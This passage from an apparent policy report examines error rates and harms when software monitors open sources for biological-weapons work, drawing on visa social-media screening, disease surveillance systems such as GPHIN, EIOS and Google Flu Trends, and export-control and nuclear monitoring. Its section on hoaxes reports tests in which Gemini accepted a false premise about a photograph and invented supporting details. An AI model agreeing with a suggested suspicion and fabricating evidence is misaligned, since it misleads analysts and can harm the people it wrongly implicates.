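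*DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (DHS OIG, 2017), a review by the department's inspector general, found that officials had started the trials without deciding what would count as success. In one trial, officers asked applicants to volunteer their user names, then looked for their accounts both with an automated tool and by hand. The agency decided that the tool was not viable because the accounts it found did not always belong to the applicants and officers had to check the matches themselves. Searching by hand was more effective at finding accounts. Without a benchmark, the agency could not say how accurate the tool needed to be.

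The tool therefore had difficulty matching accounts to people, a step that comes before judging the content of any post. The applicants in that trial had given the government their real names, and many had also given their user names, but people on a pseudonymous science forum have usually given it neither.

The memo by Taylor and Rodríguez became public in a lawsuit, along with a table of results from one screening programme whose name officials had redacted. Screeners found derogatory information in 17 cases, possibly some in eight more, and none in 2,474. The rate was 0.7 per cent, or 1 per cent with the doubtful cases. Derogatory information covers much more than danger, and the agency's 2017 guidance, released in the same file, included marriage fraud and user names that refer to violence. The table gives no outcomes, so the number of real threats among the 17 could be zero.

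The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the screening, noted that the agency had described its threshold for flagging as low. Getting few flags with a low threshold suggests that there was little to find, although screeners may also have missed accounts.

The 2017 guidance warned officers that slang, sarcasm and missing context could make a post hard to interpret. Officers had to let applicants respond before using a post against them, and could accept credible testimony that it was a joke. The applicant's response is a second check that adds new information. Officers could get it because they knew who the applicant was and could ask them about the post, usually at an interview, whereas someone reading a stranger's forum post cannot interview the author.

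In 2019 the State Department began requiring nearly all visa applicants to list the social media usernames they had used in the previous five years. The National Counterterrorism Center later judged that using these names had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy" of its systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. In emails from April 2021, officials worried that this statement would make the usernames look useless and discussed rewording it.

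The institute had challenged the rule in court, so it had a reason to publicise the finding, but the government itself made the judgement. That judgement was about adding account names to other checks, a narrower question than whether software can spot danger in what people write.

The screening has grown anyway. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute also involved in the lawsuit, reports that in March 2025 the immigration agency proposed collecting account names from an estimated 3.6 million people a year. In August 2026 the State Department defended its online checks after a report that it was extending them to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals, according to IANS's *US defends wider social media visa checks* (2026).

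### When low precision is acceptable

A system with low precision can still be useful if its false alarms do little harm. Airport staff almost never find a bomb when they search bags, but few passengers want them to stop, because a search takes a couple of minutes and the owner gets the bag back.

Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, presented a version of this argument to the US Senate in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), a month after Jonas and Harper's paper appeared. He accepted the arithmetic. In his example, software with 99.9 per cent accuracy searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and produces about 300,000 false flags, or about 100 for every correct one.

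But he thought the critics were wrong to assume a single search of the whole population, with unacceptable consequences for everyone it flagged. A sensible system would start with a group in which real cases were more common, screen it cheaply and leniently, and apply slower, more intrusive checks only to the people who remained. A flag would justify a closer look but never count as proof.

Taipale also argued that software could address the shortage of past attacks by searching for the steps that lead up to one, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. Investigators could then find people the software had missed through their links to people it had found. He acknowledged that real systems still needed testing.

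These answers are less convincing for biology. The early steps towards a biological weapon that might show up in open text are mostly studying microbiology and writing about it, which are lawful and common. Following links also works best against groups, but the Justice Department concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters acted alone.

Taipale's broader point was that any decision made without complete information has to balance the cost of missing a real case against the cost of a false flag. An inequality can express this. Reviewing a flag is worthwhile if:

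p × q × L > r + (1 − p) × h

Here p is the precision, and q is the chance that reviewing a real case leads someone to prevent the harm. L is the loss they would prevent, r is the cost of the review, and h is the average harm a false flag does to the person or institution concerned.

In the first invented example, p was about 0.0009, or one real flag in 1,100. If a review costs $25, one real case in ten leads to prevention, and a false flag harms nobody, reviewing a flag is worthwhile when the loss prevented is more than about $280,000. If each false flag did $1,000 of harm, through a delayed paper or an unpleasant interview, the loss would have to exceed about $11 million. A serious epidemic would cost far more than either amount, so reviewing flags would be worthwhile in both cases.

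That result should make people suspicious of the argument, because a large enough L will justify almost any amount of surveillance as long as p and q are not zero. Nobody knows p or q. Officials doubted or ignored several correct warnings, which suggests that q may be small, and monitoring cannot find attackers who post nothing. L is an average over all real cases, and most would be closer to the attempts to buy ricin online than to an epidemic.

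The review cost r also has to include the value of other work the reviewers could have done, which was Jonas and Harper's complaint. An agency with 2,500 spare hours might prevent more harm by following up on people whose relatives have already reported them. The inequality covers only what happens after a flag, so it leaves out any harm from reading everyone's posts.

Since nobody can estimate the left-hand side with much confidence, it is safer to judge a monitoring proposal by whether r and h are small. Software that ranks research proposals for a biosafety committee, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, does well because the committee already reviews the proposals and a false flag does little harm. Screening preprints before they appear also does fairly well if the server does not share its flags and delays a paper by only a day or two. Sharing flags between servers would raise h sharply.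 Smith and colleagues' idea of checking a government's own treaty report is harmless and takes few resources, but it is unlikely to avert a catastrophe.

The treaty schemes are harder to judge. Under Zakaria and Naik's plan or the Georgetown pilot, a false alarm would affect a government, and officials in a small ministry would have to find time to reply. Jeremias and Himmel's volunteers could publish their suspicions, so nobody could limit the harm from a false one. DiNanno gave too little detail to estimate either kind of harm.

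False alarms about individuals' posts are hard to check and can harm the people flagged. A reviewer first has to find out who wrote the post, which the immigration trials showed to be slow, and the wrongly flagged person may end up talking to the police. An explicit threat to release a disease at a named event is an exception, because few harmless texts contain one and the police would have to look into it however they heard of it.

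### Hoaxes and planted evidence

These calculations cover only accidental false flags, in which a harmless text happens to resemble a dangerous one, but some people cause false flags on purpose. A hoaxer who threatens to spread a disease writes the kind of text the system is designed to flag, so specificity measured on ordinary posts wouldn't show how well it handles hoaxes. The police can't ignore a threat just because most threats are empty, so they have to find the author. That takes much longer than 15 minutes, while a hoaxer can write another threat in almost no time.

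False claims about other people can do more damage, especially when they seem to come from several places at once. In the essay *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens, a specialist in open-source investigation, gives a hypothetical example. An anonymous account warns that an activist group is planning violence. Five accounts quote the warning, a Telegram channel reposts it, and a low-quality news site reports growing concern. An analyst finds plenty of references to the threat, but they all lead back to one account with no earlier history.

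Bayes' rule shows how much such copying can mislead. Suppose the odds of a claim about a laboratory being true are one to 1,000, and a report of this kind is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then triples the odds, so one report raises them to three to 1,000 and five raise them to 243 to 1,000, a probability of about 20 per cent. Five copies of one report should leave the odds at three to 1,000, but software that counted mentions would treat the copies as independent and overstate the odds about 80-fold.

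AI has made copies harder to recognise because it can produce many fluent articles, translations and plausible personal profiles. Dekens adds that an AI search tool may then summarise these as "several online sources", which makes a single rumour look like a body of evidence. He treats such a summary as a lead and advises analysts to trace the claim to its origin themselves.

AI models can also be poor at spotting fakes. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is open-source intelligence) describes tests that staff of the human-rights group WITNESS ran on images. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted an AI-generated picture of Times Square as genuine. Gemini correctly identified Kyiv as the location of a photographed missile strike when the testers asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that the photograph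 showed fires in Los Angeles, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details.

Models have improved since those tests, some of which date from October 2025, and images are a different problem from text. Even so, the Kyiv example is a warning for anyone who would use a model to review flags, because a model asked to confirm a suspicion may simply agree.

States also plant stories. Filippa Lentzos and Gemma Bowsher of King's College London, writing for Centrum Balticum, describe an organised campaign of false claims about military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which has reached arms-control meetings. The claims spread mainly through state-affiliated media, messaging networks and supposed experts, who combine technical language with misused scientific images. Campaigners increasingly use AI to fabricate laboratory scenes and expert statements. Lentzos and Bowsher expect them to cite real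 laboratory accidents as proof of older false claims.

A system that monitored open sources for treaty violations would process all this material. It might flag a Ukrainian public-health laboratory largely because so many texts repeated accusations against it. The government behind the accusations could then cite the flag as independent support, and the laboratory would have to answer the same false charge again.

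Reviewers could prevent some of this by checking where a claim began, but that takes time. If it raised the average review from 15 minutes to an hour, reviewers for the first hypothetical system would need about 10,000 hours, or six people working for a year, to find its nine real cases. The CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Disinformation Tracker, launched in 2025 under a G7 initiative, catalogues such incidents and might shorten the work by helping reviewers recognise false stories that analysts have already recorded. Reviewers would still have to investigate new stories from the beginning.

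## What disease surveillance from the web has shown

Nobody has measured how often software is wrong when it searches public text for dangerous biological work. Public-health agencies have some error rates for outbreak detection, because they have used software to search world news for signs of disease since the 1990s. They call this event-based surveillance, to distinguish it from the routine counting of cases that hospitals and laboratories report.

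### From a news story to a confirmed outbreak

The simplest of these services is ProMED, an email list that the International Society for Infectious Diseases started in 1994. Volunteers in 32 countries scanned the media without any AI, and experts reviewed each report before it went to nearly 80,000 subscribers, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). By contrast, HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital founded in 2006, uses software to collect, sort and map reports without waiting for a person to check them.

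Canada's GPHIN, which began as a prototype in 1997, uses both software and people. The software collects about 7,000 articles a day, removes duplicates, translates and categorizes the rest, and gives each a relevance score. It discards about half, and analysts read the other 3,500 or so. They put between 1,000 and 1,500 of these in a database for subscribers and choose a handful for a daily report to Canadian officials. For a particularly worrying event, they can also email subscribers in Canada and abroad an alert that links to a single article.

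The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) relies mostly on journalism. One commercial news service supplies 84 per cent of its input, and Twitter supplies about 2 per cent. Its record is therefore mainly evidence about monitoring news, and it offers little guidance on how well software would handle forum threads or pseudonymous posts.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then tries to find out whether a report is true. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how WHO's verification team worked in the late 1990s. The team first asked whether an event might matter internationally, for example because it was unusually deadly or could cross a border. If so, it emailed WHO's regional office, which asked the country's health authorities for details, usually through WHO's representative there. The team could also ask aid organizations working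 nearby. While it was still checking, the team told about 800 health professionals what it knew, but it told the public only about outbreaks that officials had confirmed.

Since 2007 the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, have given this procedure a legal basis. WHO can ask a government to verify an unofficial report, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The Biological Weapons Convention gives no official a similar power.

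### How often unofficial sources came first

Between July 1997 and July 1999 WHO's team listed 246 outbreaks, and it first heard of 71 per cent of them from unofficial sources such as the media, online discussion groups and charities. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, a later study of about 110 outbreaks, found a share of 70 per cent. The official reports in that study came a median of 1.26 days later than the unofficial ones. When the first official report contained more information than the unofficial one, the median delay was nearly a week, so some of the delay brought better information.

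*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that outbreaks became public an average of ten days sooner after they began when nongovernmental sources reported them first than when governmental sources did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Few of the rumours that WHO pursued were baseless. Besides the 246 listed outbreaks, the team followed up 69 reports that it left off the list, mostly because the events were real but too minor or too ordinary. Of the 315 reports in total, it could not substantiate six and never reached a conclusion on seven. These figures are low partly because the team had picked the 315 from a much larger number of reports. The team also could not count outbreaks that nobody outside the affected area had heard of.

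For outbreaks with a known start date, the team received the first report a median of 18 days after the outbreak began, and by this measure unofficial sources were no faster than official ones. WHO usually verified a report within a few days of receiving it, and important reports within 48 hours.

### The cost of reading more

Many national agencies now use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed in 2017. By the pandemic it was gathering material from more than 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Each agency chooses which sources to read.

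Germany's Robert Koch Institute tested its choice of sources over two weeks in July 2023. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the duty officer read the usual 56 sources while an evaluator read more than 1,000. The institute reported 20 noteworthy signals in that time. On the day of screening, the small set contained 15 of them and the large set 16. The other four came from official channels closed to the public, so reading more of the web would not have found them. The large set provided one extra signal and a median gain of half a day, but the evaluator had to go through 35,546 articles, compared with 1,138 for the small set.

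*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on five months of monitoring by South Korea's disease agency in 2023. Eight trained staff reduced 99,945 items to 2,844 signals, checked these against other sources, and kept 425 as possible threats to the country.

| Reader | Articles | Items kept | Articles per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Koch Institute, 56 sources, two weeks | 1,138 | 15 | 76 |
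| Robert Koch Institute, over 1,000 sources, two weeks | 35,546 | 16 | about 2,200 |
| South Korea, five months | 99,945 | 425 | about 235 |

Each agency decided for itself what to keep, so the table can't be used to rank them. But it shows that a system can be useful even when well under 2 per cent of what its staff read turns out to matter. An analyst can dismiss most irrelevant news stories at a glance. A suspicion about somebody's research takes much longer to dismiss, so the same ratio would take far more staff time.

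Kim and colleagues also compared their events with 20 that WHO had posted. The Korean agency had recorded 15 of the 20. It had learned of seven from WHO and found the other eight itself, an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. That average overstates the Korean system's lead, because it leaves out the cases in which WHO was first and compares the day the Korean agency noticed a report with the day WHO finished checking and published it.

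In Germany, the evaluators found that 21 of the institute's 56 chosen sources were no longer supplying articles, though EIOS still listed 16 of the 21 as active. The officers had not noticed this in daily use because they read the articles that arrived and had no reason to suspect that others were missing.

### December 2019 and Canada's missing alert

On 30 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about cases of unexplained pneumonia, and copies leaked onto Chinese social media. Three services in North America picked up the news that night. A GPHIN analyst saw it at 10.30 pm Eastern time, HealthMap's software sent an automatic alert at 11.12 pm, and ProMED published a notice just before midnight.

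HealthMap sent its alert less than an hour before ProMED, but its software rated the report only three out of five for seriousness, and its staff took days to recognize the report's importance, according to the Associated Press. ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had started work on the ProMED notice hours before HealthMap's alert, after a worrying email from a contact. GPHIN's analysts later searched articles from several earlier months and found nothing that would have let them warn anyone sooner.

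The services' near-simultaneous warnings all depended on information that had leaked from Wuhan, so they did not independently confirm one another. The services also share data. HealthMap takes in ProMED's reports, and GPHIN supplies about a fifth of what EIOS collects. This overlap is still useful as a backup if one service fails.

GPHIN sent no alert about COVID-19. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the network sent between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019. In 2018 the Public Health Agency began requiring senior managers to approve each alert, and it did not tell subscribers. Agency officials said they wanted to ensure "appropriate awareness" of emerging issues, and that a COVID-19 alert would have been unnecessary because other sources had already spread the news.

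In the Government of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), an independent panel concluded that somebody had told the network's analysts to pause alerts, but it could find no document recording who had asked for this or why. Some senior managers had worried that foreign readers would take an alert as Canada's official position on events in their country. Others who oversaw the network could not tell the panel what alerts were for.

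The lapse probably mattered little to the course of the pandemic. Canadian officials read about the outbreak in GPHIN's daily report on 31 December, and the agency's president and chief public health officer acted on a special report the next morning. Canada's larger failure came after detection. The agency made five rapid risk assessments with a method that could not estimate the likelihood of a pandemic, and it rated the impact as low in the first four. It raised the rating on 16 March 2020, when the country had 401 confirmed cases.

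The managers' worry would be stronger in arms control, because an alert that a foreign laboratory might be making a weapon would look much more like an accusation. A government that hesitated to forward a newspaper article about pneumonia might never forward one about weapons, however good its software.

The panel's final report for the Public Health Agency of Canada also identified a problem with corrections. Canadian officials would probably learn from the daily report that an alert was false, but subscribers abroad did not receive that report and had to look up the outcome themselves. This is a nuisance when the alert is a false rumour of cholera, but a researcher named in a false alert would want the correction to reach everyone who received the alert.

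### Google's flu estimates

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu from how often people searched for certain terms, without using news reports or analysts. Google's engineers had checked 50 million common search terms to find those that rose and fell with official figures for doctor visits. Those figures take a week or more to appear, but Google could produce an estimate almost at once.

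David Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends' estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it was more than double the official figure. The researchers thought some search terms had matched the official data by coincidence, because there were so many terms and only 1,152 data points to match them to. They also thought Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had changed what people typed.

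Carrying forward three-week-old official figures gave better flu estimates than Google's search-based method. Combining the two did better still, so the search data did contain some information. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues could find the errors in Google Flu Trends because the government kept publishing its own flu counts. A system that looked for dangerous biological work would have no official count to compare its results with. The way people write online is also changing, partly because chatbots now write some of it, so the system's error rate could drift for years before anyone noticed.

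### Newer systems that use AI

WHO released a new version of EIOS to users in September 2025 and formally launched it in Berlin on 13 October. EIOS (2025) announced that the new version used artificial intelligence, new data sources and a better multilingual interface, and that WHO would retire the old one by the end of the year. More than 110 countries were using the system by then, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO says it can use large language models, among other techniques, to collect material from websites, including figures such as the number of suspected cases. The German and Korean results date from 2023, so they don't measure the new version's performance.

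In the United States, Boston University and Boston Children's Hospital launched the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis, and Communications Network (BEACON) in 2025 (Stanton, 2025, *BEACON Launches Today, Delivering AI-powered Global Disease Surveillance*). BEACON divides the work between people and software differently from GPHIN. According to Boston University, BEACON's analysts select the reports worth investigating. The AI then sifts the information, proposes a threat level and drafts a summary, which specialists edit and put in context. A poor draft takes an editor some time to fix, whereas a poor filter can remove an important article before anyone has seen it.

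In August 2026, the Joint Research Centre described exploratory research which found that AI could pull together scattered outbreak reports faster than people could. The Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) nevertheless calls for human oversight before agencies use such tools in real surveillance.

WHO's ambitions for disease surveillance are growing faster than the published evaluations of it. In October 2026 WHO (2026) set out a plan for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. AI is one of the plan's five main initiatives, according to allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026). Faster monitoring of online discussion will help only if somebody writes about the threat within those 24 hours, and nobody outside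 Wuhan appears to have done so in December 2019.

### Two American warnings

The US government has also tried to detect biological attacks directly. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security began installing air samplers in large cities under a programme called BioWatch. Technicians collected the filters and tested them for genetic material from a few dangerous microbes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed BioWatch in 2015. By then the samplers had produced more than a hundred positive results, none from an attack, because bacteria naturally present in the environment had set off the tests.

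Defenders of BioWatch objected to the term "false alarm" because the tests had correctly found bacterial DNA. Critics replied that a city needs to know whether somebody has attacked it. Software that flags a paper on a dangerous virus invites the same dispute, since it may identify the subject correctly but misjudge the danger. The auditors mainly complained that the department had no reliable information on what kinds of attack BioWatch could detect. They advised the department not to pay for upgrades until it had that information.

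The GAO also reviewed the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which Congress set up in 2007 to combine information from across the government and spot biological threats early. In 2009 and 2015 the auditors found that other agencies were giving it little data and few staff. Some of those agencies also said they learned little from its reports. The centre had a clear legal mandate, but other agencies had few reasons to hand over sensitive information to a newcomer. A treaty body trying to combine governments' data would face the same reluctance from 189 member states instead of a few federal departments.

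### How deliberate work differs

Outbreaks are common enough for analysts to learn from experience. WHO's Western Pacific office recorded 2,396 events in nine years, about 266 a year, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region*. Roughly half were outbreaks of infectious disease, and nearly a quarter were cases of bird flu. An analyst who misjudges a report usually finds out within days, but one who monitors for secret weapons work might not see a confirmed case in an entire career.

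Doctors can also settle most questions about an outbreak by testing patients, but a test doesn't show why the microbe is there. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Laboratories identified the bacterium promptly, but health officials at first attributed the outbreak to poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The deliberate cause became known the following year, after the group's leader publicly accused some of its members.

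*Planning against Biological Terrorism*, a review of American outbreak investigations, describes seven laboratory workers at a New Hampshire hospital who fell ill in 1997. Most had a strain closely related to one that their laboratory kept in stock. Even with access to the patients, samples and building, the investigators could not rule out that someone had deliberately infected the first two. A reader of public text would have far less information.

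Outbreak reports rarely accuse anyone, and health officials can investigate cholera without suspecting anybody. A suspicion of weapons work, however, always concerns a laboratory, a government or a named person. Outbreak reports can still do harm, because a false rumour of plague may reduce a country's trade and tourism, and people who raise an alarm can suffer for it. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new pneumonia.

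### Measuring a system that seldom finds anything

These differences affect every measure of performance. WHO's team left only seven of its 315 reports unresolved, so it could calculate how many were true. A system that looked for dangerous biological work would probably leave most of its flags unresolved. Suppose its reviewers examine 100 flags, confirm two, clear 38 and can't decide about the other 60. Its precision could be anything from 2 per cent, if all of those 60 were harmless, to 62 per cent, if all were correct. An operator could report either figure, depending on how it counted the unresolved flags.

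Measuring sensitivity requires a list of real cases. The Korean agency could use WHO's postings as an outside list. The Robert Koch Institute had to calculate its 75 per cent from the signals it had reported itself, which leaves out anything that all its sources missed. With only 20 signals, the true figure could lie between 53 and 88 per cent. No one has even an incomplete list of current secret weapons work. Timeliness is no easier to measure, because a hidden project has no official announcement to compare with the date of detection.

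An operator might have to judge a system that has found nothing. *Use of Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources for global event-based surveillance* reports that health officials using EIOS at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 reviewed 587 signals and judged that none would significantly affect the Games. This result was plausible because pandemic restrictions had suppressed many other infections. If reviewers of biological flags resolved 1,000 and found no real case, they could be fairly confident that fewer than three in 1,000 such flags were real, but they would not know whether the system had missed anything.

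The burden of monitoring is easier to measure. An operator can record how many hours reviewers spent, how many people or institutions they contacted, how long each waited for an answer and whether corrections reached everyone who had seen the original flag. It can also record what the recipients did with the information, which health agencies have struggled to establish. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues asked the institute's six officers whether signals from EIOS led to public-health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two did neither. The officers also disagreed about whether telling another official counted as action.

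## What export-control and nuclear monitoring has shown

Export-control officers and nuclear inspectors deal with buyers and governments who sometimes lie, as anyone monitoring for secret biological work would have to. Disease surveillance has less of this problem because few people involved in an outbreak are trying to hide it. Officers and inspectors use open sources, and some have begun to use AI. They also have legal powers to demand answers, which a reader of public posts lacks.

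### When information counts as an export

Export-control laws require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain items abroad. For biology, the main lists of such items come from the Australia Group, whose members are 42 states and the European Union. Each member state puts the shared lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions (Brockmann and Héau, 2025, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*). The lists include pathogens, toxins, equipment that both vaccine makers and weapons makers could use, and related software and technology.

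In export control, technology means the technical data or assistance that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A company can therefore export it by email, through a shared folder in the cloud, or by giving technical advice. An officer can compare a machine's specifications with the figures on the control list. Instructions are harder to judge, because the officer has to decide whether somebody would need them to make or use a controlled item.

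Export-control laws exempt most of the knowledge that scientists exchange. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues list three British exemptions: information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and patent filings. Information is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on passing it on. Basic research is work done mainly to gain new knowledge, without a specific practical aim. US law has similar exemptions for published information and for fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Compliance staff at the University of Liverpool check the exemptions only after asking whether anyone involved is known or suspected to want the material for weapons. If so, the controls apply.

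A microbiologist who emails an unpublished production method to a partner abroad may therefore need a licence. Once the method is on a preprint server, the partner can download it, translate it and forward it to anyone without a licence. Two Dutch courts considered whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such a method, but did not settle the question.

Export law exempts nearly all of the papers, preprints, patents and public posts that monitoring software would read. A flag on a published abstract would not normally lead to a licensing decision, because the information is already public and the author has usually broken no law by posting it. Exempt text can still be harmful. The exemption exists because legislators chose to leave open science alone, and officials couldn't recall a published paper anyway.

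Sharma and colleagues built their keyword filter for preprints partly from the Australia Group's list, which is meant to help officials screen shipments. Exporting a listed bacterium generally requires a licence, but publishing a paper that names it generally does not. The filter therefore found papers on subjects that regulators care about, but few of those papers would have needed a regulator's permission.

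### The Dutch licence case

In 2012 the Dutch government became the first in Europe to require an export licence for a scientific manuscript, the H5N1 bird flu paper by Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication but had no legal means to do so, and export control was the only tool they could find, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), which includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy.

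On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending the detailed results of Fouchier's H5N1 study outside the European Union required a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier at first refused to apply, then did so under protest. Publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000. The government granted the licence on 27 April, the month after the American advisory board dropped its objections, Medical Xpress reported in *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012).

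*Science* published the paper on 22 June, seven weeks after *Nature* published a similar study by an American group. The European Society for Virology (2015) blamed the licence for this delay, but Fouchier had his licence five days before the *Nature* paper appeared. The licence can therefore explain the delay only if *Science* had put off its preparations while waiting for it.

The dispute was mainly about whether the research was fundamental, because EU rules exempt fundamental research but not applied research. Fouchier said it was, but Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier had elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Many scientists describe their work in both ways, because they are curious about a virus and their funders want practical benefits. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences. Like the Biological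 Weapons Convention, the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, which a manuscript may not make clear.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court, but on 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, partly on the basis of Security Council Resolution 1540. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit.

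The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law gives the date as 15 July, while slides from a treaty meeting that August, in the files of UNODA (2021), the UN disarmament office, give 22 June. The judges held that Erasmus had nothing to appeal against because it already had its licence, and that the lower court should not have taken the case.

The annulment did not settle whether the H5N1 work was fundamental research or whether a government may require a licence for a manuscript at all. The Dutch government took the outcome as support for its approach. Van der Bruggen thought scientists would keep applying for licences because few would risk publishing without one. Anyone who wanted a ruling on either question would have to go to court before applying.

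He also saw no guidance on digital publication in the rulings. An article in a Dutch journal might not formally leave the country, but people abroad could read it within minutes. Conference talks raise the same problem. Fouchier had already announced his first results at a meeting in Malta in September 2011.

That talk alerted counter-terrorism officials, so public information did give a warning in this case. But Fouchier had announced the work under his own name, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded it. The funders and safety officers had known about it for years. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

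### Trade records for biological equipment

Customs offices usually record a shipment both when it leaves one country and when it enters another. Governments send the totals to a UN database that anyone can search for free. Gunnar Jeremias assessed these data for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance*, a collection by Borrett, Hanham and colleagues (2020). He saw the rise in Iraq's imports of growth media from half a tonne to 40 tonnes as proof that trade records can help.

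The database is much less useful for other biological items. Traders label goods with internationally agreed six-digit codes, and one code may cover many products. UN inspectors in Iraq used lists of about 40 relevant items, but only one of them, prepared culture media, has its own code. You therefore can't tell from the public figures how many fermenters a country imported.

Customs experts and researchers at Hamburg University had developed separate codes for dual-use biological items by 2007. The states that manage the system rejected them that year and another proposal in 2013, for reasons that remain unclear. States revise the system's codes every five years, so any member could propose the dual-use codes again.

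Trade records also leave out smuggled goods and whatever a country makes for itself. Importing and exporting countries rarely report the same figures for the same trade, often because they value goods differently. An analyst would notice if a country that normally imports one tonne of growth media a year suddenly bought 40. The same purchase would not stand out in a country that imports 5,000 tonnes a year, because its total normally varies by 500 tonnes from year to year. Jeremias concluded that trade data had no value on their own and that analysts should use them to support other evidence.

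Even so, trade data are easier to check than online discussion, because two customs offices with no reason to coordinate usually record the same shipment, while a forum post has no second record.

### Nuclear declarations and open sources

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most states have agreed to declare their nuclear material and where they use it, and the agency's inspectors measure the material and take samples. Its analysts also check scientific papers, news reports and satellite images for anything that doesn't fit a state's declarations.

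For example, chemists at a national laboratory might publish a paper on separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, although their government has declared no such work. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the chemists did the experiment abroad, simulated it on a computer, or used an amount that an official forgot to report. Because the agency has a declaration to compare with the paper, it can ask the government about the discrepancy, check the answer against the laboratory's records, and send inspectors to take samples.

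Nuclear material is also easier to track than microbes. A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which states have to account for by weight. An inspector would learn little from weighing a laboratory's stock of microbes, because the laboratory can grow a large quantity from a small sample.

Members of the public can now do part of this work. In the same collection by Borrett and colleagues, Melissa Hanham describes how Jeffrey Lewis and his team found a possible uranium enrichment site at Kangson, North Korea, in 2018. She notes that commercial satellites photograph the whole planet every day, and that analysts can share the pictures because no government owns them. But Hanham did not think satellite images could replace IAEA inspections. The agency's inspectors had left North Korea in 2009, so none of them could enter the building at Kangson to check.

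Nuclear specialists are also exploring machine learning for inspections, such as analysing footage from surveillance cameras. Smith and colleagues see such tools as aids to human reviewers. Analysing the footage is a fairly well-defined task because the state has agreed to the cameras and declared what should be happening in front of them.

### Lists of restricted institutes

Export controls apply to buyers as well as goods. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations, including Chinese research institutes, that exporters may not supply with certain items without a licence. To add an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US security or foreign-policy interests, which is a much lower standard than proof in court.

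Public notices of export-control listings usually give a short reason but not the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials relied on an institute's own papers, purchase records or spies. The listings are therefore poor evidence about monitoring, because an institute could be listed without any contribution from open sources. Mistakes are also hard to contest, because the institute can't see the facts behind the decision.

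Exporters already use AI to compare customers' names, aliases and addresses with sanctions lists and company registers, according to Smith and colleagues. Two organisations may have similar names, so exporters face the same problem as the American officers who tried to match visa applicants to social media accounts. However, an exporter can ask the customer for more documents before shipping.

### AI in classification and licensing

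Officials and exporters have to classify each item by deciding whether it is on a control list and under which entry. Brockmann and Héau found that few licensing authorities had announced any use of AI for their work, and that customs services seemed to be adopting it faster. Their most concrete example is a South Korean system that makes an initial classification of large numbers of items for nuclear power plants and research reactors.

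Other systems mainly answer questions. Australia's defence department has a public chatbot that explains the country's export rules, though its website warns that the answers may be wrong. The US State Department's office for defence trade has a similar assistant. In all of these cases, a person still makes the decision.

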